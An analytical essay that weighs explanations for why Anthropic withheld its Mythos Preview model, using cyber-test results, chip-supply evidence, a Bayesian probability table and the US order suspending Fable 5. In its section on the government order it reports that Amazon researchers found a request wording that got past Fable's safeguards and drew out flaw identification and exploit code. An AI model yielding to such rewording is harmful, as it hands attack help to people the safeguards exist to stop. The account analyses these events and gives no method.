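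Still, the partners include some of the richest companies, and free credits are a common way to win large customers. All the named partners are American, which would also suit a company worried about Chinese developers copying its model. But Google and Microsoft build competing models, so a company worried mainly about copying would have had some reason to leave them out.

The late-April plan to add 70 organisations is only weak evidence for any one explanation over the others. Anthropic could have wanted to expand to reach more defenders, more customers or more attention, and even a company short of chips might find enough for 70 more organisations. After the government objected, Anthropic may have kept the group small in May, if it did, because officials wanted it to.

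### Was the model really that good at hacking?

The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. In one set of exercises, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

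A harder test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. Mythos was therefore clearly better than a model already in public use, but the difference was one of degree. A newer version, tested in May, finished the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in three of ten (Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

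The simulated networks had no staff defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Anthropic's claims about real software can be partly checked. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. It also combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine. The maintainers have fixed all of these. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. When it later publishes the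 details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic already had them in April. This makes it risky for a company to invent flaws for publicity.

Anthropic's count of "thousands" of serious flaws is harder to check. *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a transcript and summary of a Bloomberg interview, lists 271 in the Firefox browser.

All this counts against the idea that Anthropic had only a marketing story. It is much weaker evidence against the other two rival explanations, since a company could have a dangerous model and still withhold it mainly because it lacked chips or wanted to keep prices high.

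### Chips, deals and the date of release

Anthropic was short of computing power that spring and at times struggled to keep its services running. Amodei told Bloomberg in June that revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter, a pace that would multiply it about 80 times in a year, but that the company had planned for computing power to grow tenfold. He thought a company in that position could get more chips, but that "it might just take a month or two", which is close to the two months between the releases of Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

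An Anthropic spokesperson had said at the end of April that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The spokesperson was answering a report about the 70 extra organisations, so the remark does not necessarily contradict Amodei. Anthropic could have had enough chips for those organisations and far too few for the public.

The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* relays a theory that large new computing deals made the June release possible. The best-known deal, with Google and Broadcom, can't have done so, because its roughly 3.5 gigawatts of capacity only become available from 2027 (Quartz, 2026). Amodei also mentioned deals with Amazon and further ones to come, and evidence that chips were delivered in May would make the theory much stronger.

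When Fable returned in July, many subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on it, and after a week they had to buy credits. So chips were probably still scarce, but Anthropic sold the model and rationed it. It could have done that in April too, unless the shortage was much worse then.

The release date also fits a commercial explanation. Goldman notes that Fable came out just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed papers for its share sale, when an impressive new product was especially useful. Anthropic says that in the month before the launch it doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. This shows that it took the safeguards seriously and was also in a hurry.

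### Two versions of one model

The most useful evidence comes from comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, so they should need about the same number of chips for the same work. A chip shortage therefore can't explain why Anthropic sold one to the public and kept the other for a small group.

Copying doesn't explain the difference well either. Fable has filters against distillation, but it still gave the public Anthropic's best coding and reasoning, the abilities the Chinese copiers had wanted from Claude. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that at least 95% of sessions never triggered a switch to the weaker model. Most of what Anthropic held back was help with hacking, biology and chemistry, as the danger explanation predicts.

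Marcus also understates how strict the guardrails were when he describes them as tacked on. Anthropic deliberately set the hacking filters to block any request that didn't look very clearly safe, including many that were probably harmless, and it knew this would annoy paying users. If the April warning had been only a performance, lighter filters would have been enough.

The filters could also have had a commercial motive. Anthropic had called the model dangerous, so selling it unfiltered two months later would have looked reckless, and Anthropic could have expected lawsuits if customers used it to break into a bank. It might therefore have kept Mythos 5 restricted even if it had first withheld Mythos Preview because it lacked chips.

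By September, in the weeks before its share sale, Anthropic was trying to loosen some of its launch safeguards (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). It had deliberately made the filters too broad, so some loosening was to be expected. Unblocking plainly harmful tasks, such as building a working attack out of several flaws, would count against the company. The October programme instead reduced filtering for security professionals who passed a check.

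### Estimating the likelihoods

The table gives the author's estimate of the probability of each observation under each explanation. Each estimate is conditional on the observations in the rows above it. The British tests and the repaired flaws share a row because both reflect the same ability.

| Observation (author's estimates) | Danger | Chip shortage | Copying and sales | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
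| Defenders get access, with $100 million in credits | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Tests and repaired flaws confirm the hacking ability | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Clear signs of a chip shortage | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| General release after two months, just after the share-sale filing | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The less filtered version stays with vetted users | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Product** | **0.0756** | **0.0243** | **0.0135** | **0.0144** |
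| **Probability, from equal starting odds** | **59%** | **19%** | **11%** | **11%** |

The last row shows each product divided by the sum of all four, 0.1278. These figures are for a judge who starts by giving each explanation a 25% probability. A more cynical judge, who starts with 10% for danger and 30% for each of the others, ends with 33% for danger.

The evidence favours Anthropic's explanation but is far from proving it. The probability that Anthropic lied is lower than the remaining 41%, because that figure includes the possibility that chips mattered most but the company also sincerely feared the model. In that case, its announcement would have been incomplete rather than false.

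Two of the estimates are especially doubtful. One is the 0.3 for a release after only two months if danger mattered most. Safeguards can take anywhere from a few weeks to a year to build, and outsiders don't know how far along Anthropic was in April. The other is the 0.3 in the bottom row for each rival explanation, because fear of lawsuits or of looking inconsistent might have kept Mythos 5 restricted anyway. The next table shows the probability that danger mattered most when both estimates change.

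| | Rivals keep the version restricted: 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release after two months if danger mattered most: 0.5** | 83% | 71% | 55% |
| **0.3** | 74% | 59% | 42% |
| **0.15** | 59% | 42% | 27% |

Danger is the most likely single explanation in every cell except the bottom right, where the chip shortage overtakes it with 34%. Changing only two rows by a factor of about two is enough to vary the probability of danger widely, from 27% to 83%. The public evidence therefore doesn't justify certainty on either side.

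### Anthropic's objection to the US order

Anthropic had publicly warned that models like this were dangerous, but it complained when the government stopped it from selling one. In Stratechery, Thompson summed up the cynics' question as "why fight with the government doing exactly what you claim to want?", though he himself found Anthropic's actions understandable.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models. The researchers had found a way to word requests that got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor, that other public models could find them too, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

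Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported, more specifically, that all eight other models the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, attackers could easily get elsewhere anything that withdrawing Fable kept from them. But Anthropic did this testing itself. It was also Anthropic that reported that government testers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong, and a statement from the testers would carry more weight.

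A safety-minded company had further reason to object because the order barred foreign nationals. This shut out foreign defenders and some of Anthropic's own staff, but didn't cover American criminals. Anthropic didn't dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It asked for that power to be based on a law with a clear and fair process, which matches what Amodei had proposed the same month.

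Anthropic's response in June was still somewhat at odds with its decision in April, when it treated uncertainty as a reason to wait. Within hours of receiving a letter without details, it called the order a misunderstanding and argued for keeping the model on sale. Anthropic could answer that testers had by then spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a general way around them, and that Mythos Preview had no comparable protection in April.

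A company with either motive would very probably have objected to losing its best product. If a sincere company would object with probability 0.85 and an insincere one with probability 0.95, the likelihood ratio is about 0.9, and the probability that Anthropic is sincere falls only from 59% to 56%. Anthropic's compliance isn't evidence of sincerity, since the law required it. Anthropic also built a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts more harmless coding. The filter isn't evidence of sincerity either, because Anthropic needed the government's approval to start selling again.

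It would have been far more damaging if Anthropic had known of a serious way around the safeguards and kept it quiet, or had used the dispute to argue that the government should have no power over releases. The government also tried to slow down OpenAI. DW reports that it asked the company to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### Records that would settle the case

Anthropic's capacity plans from before 7 April would be the best test of the chip explanation. If the plans included enough chips for a general release that spring, and managers cancelled it after seeing what the model could do to other people's software, the shortage was not the reason. If the plans did not include enough chips for such a release until June, danger may have been a convenient explanation for a decision already forced by the shortage.

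Minutes of the release decisions would show which objections came up and who overruled whom. The April meeting matters most. Outsiders would want to know whether anyone proposed selling the model at a high price to any buyer, and why Anthropic rejected the idea. For June, they would want the list of tests that the safeguards had to pass and the date it was written. If Anthropic set the standard in April and Fable met it, the approaching share sale probably made little difference. If Anthropic relaxed the standard in May, that would suggest the sale had a large influence.

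The applications Anthropic turned down would help show whether it restricted the model for safety or commercial reasons. Rejecting a rich company with no security work to do would be consistent with fear of misuse, while rejecting a small group that maintains widely used software would suggest that money or scarce chips mattered more. One could test Marcus's explanation by comparing the dates of the publicity plan and the internal test results. If staff drafted the warnings before they knew how well the model could hack, he would have a strong case.

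Anthropic has commercial reasons not to publish most of this, since competitors would like to see its capacity plans. But it could show the plans and the minutes from April to the METR researchers who already work inside the company, and let them publish one sentence saying whether Anthropic would have released Mythos Preview that month if it had had enough chips.
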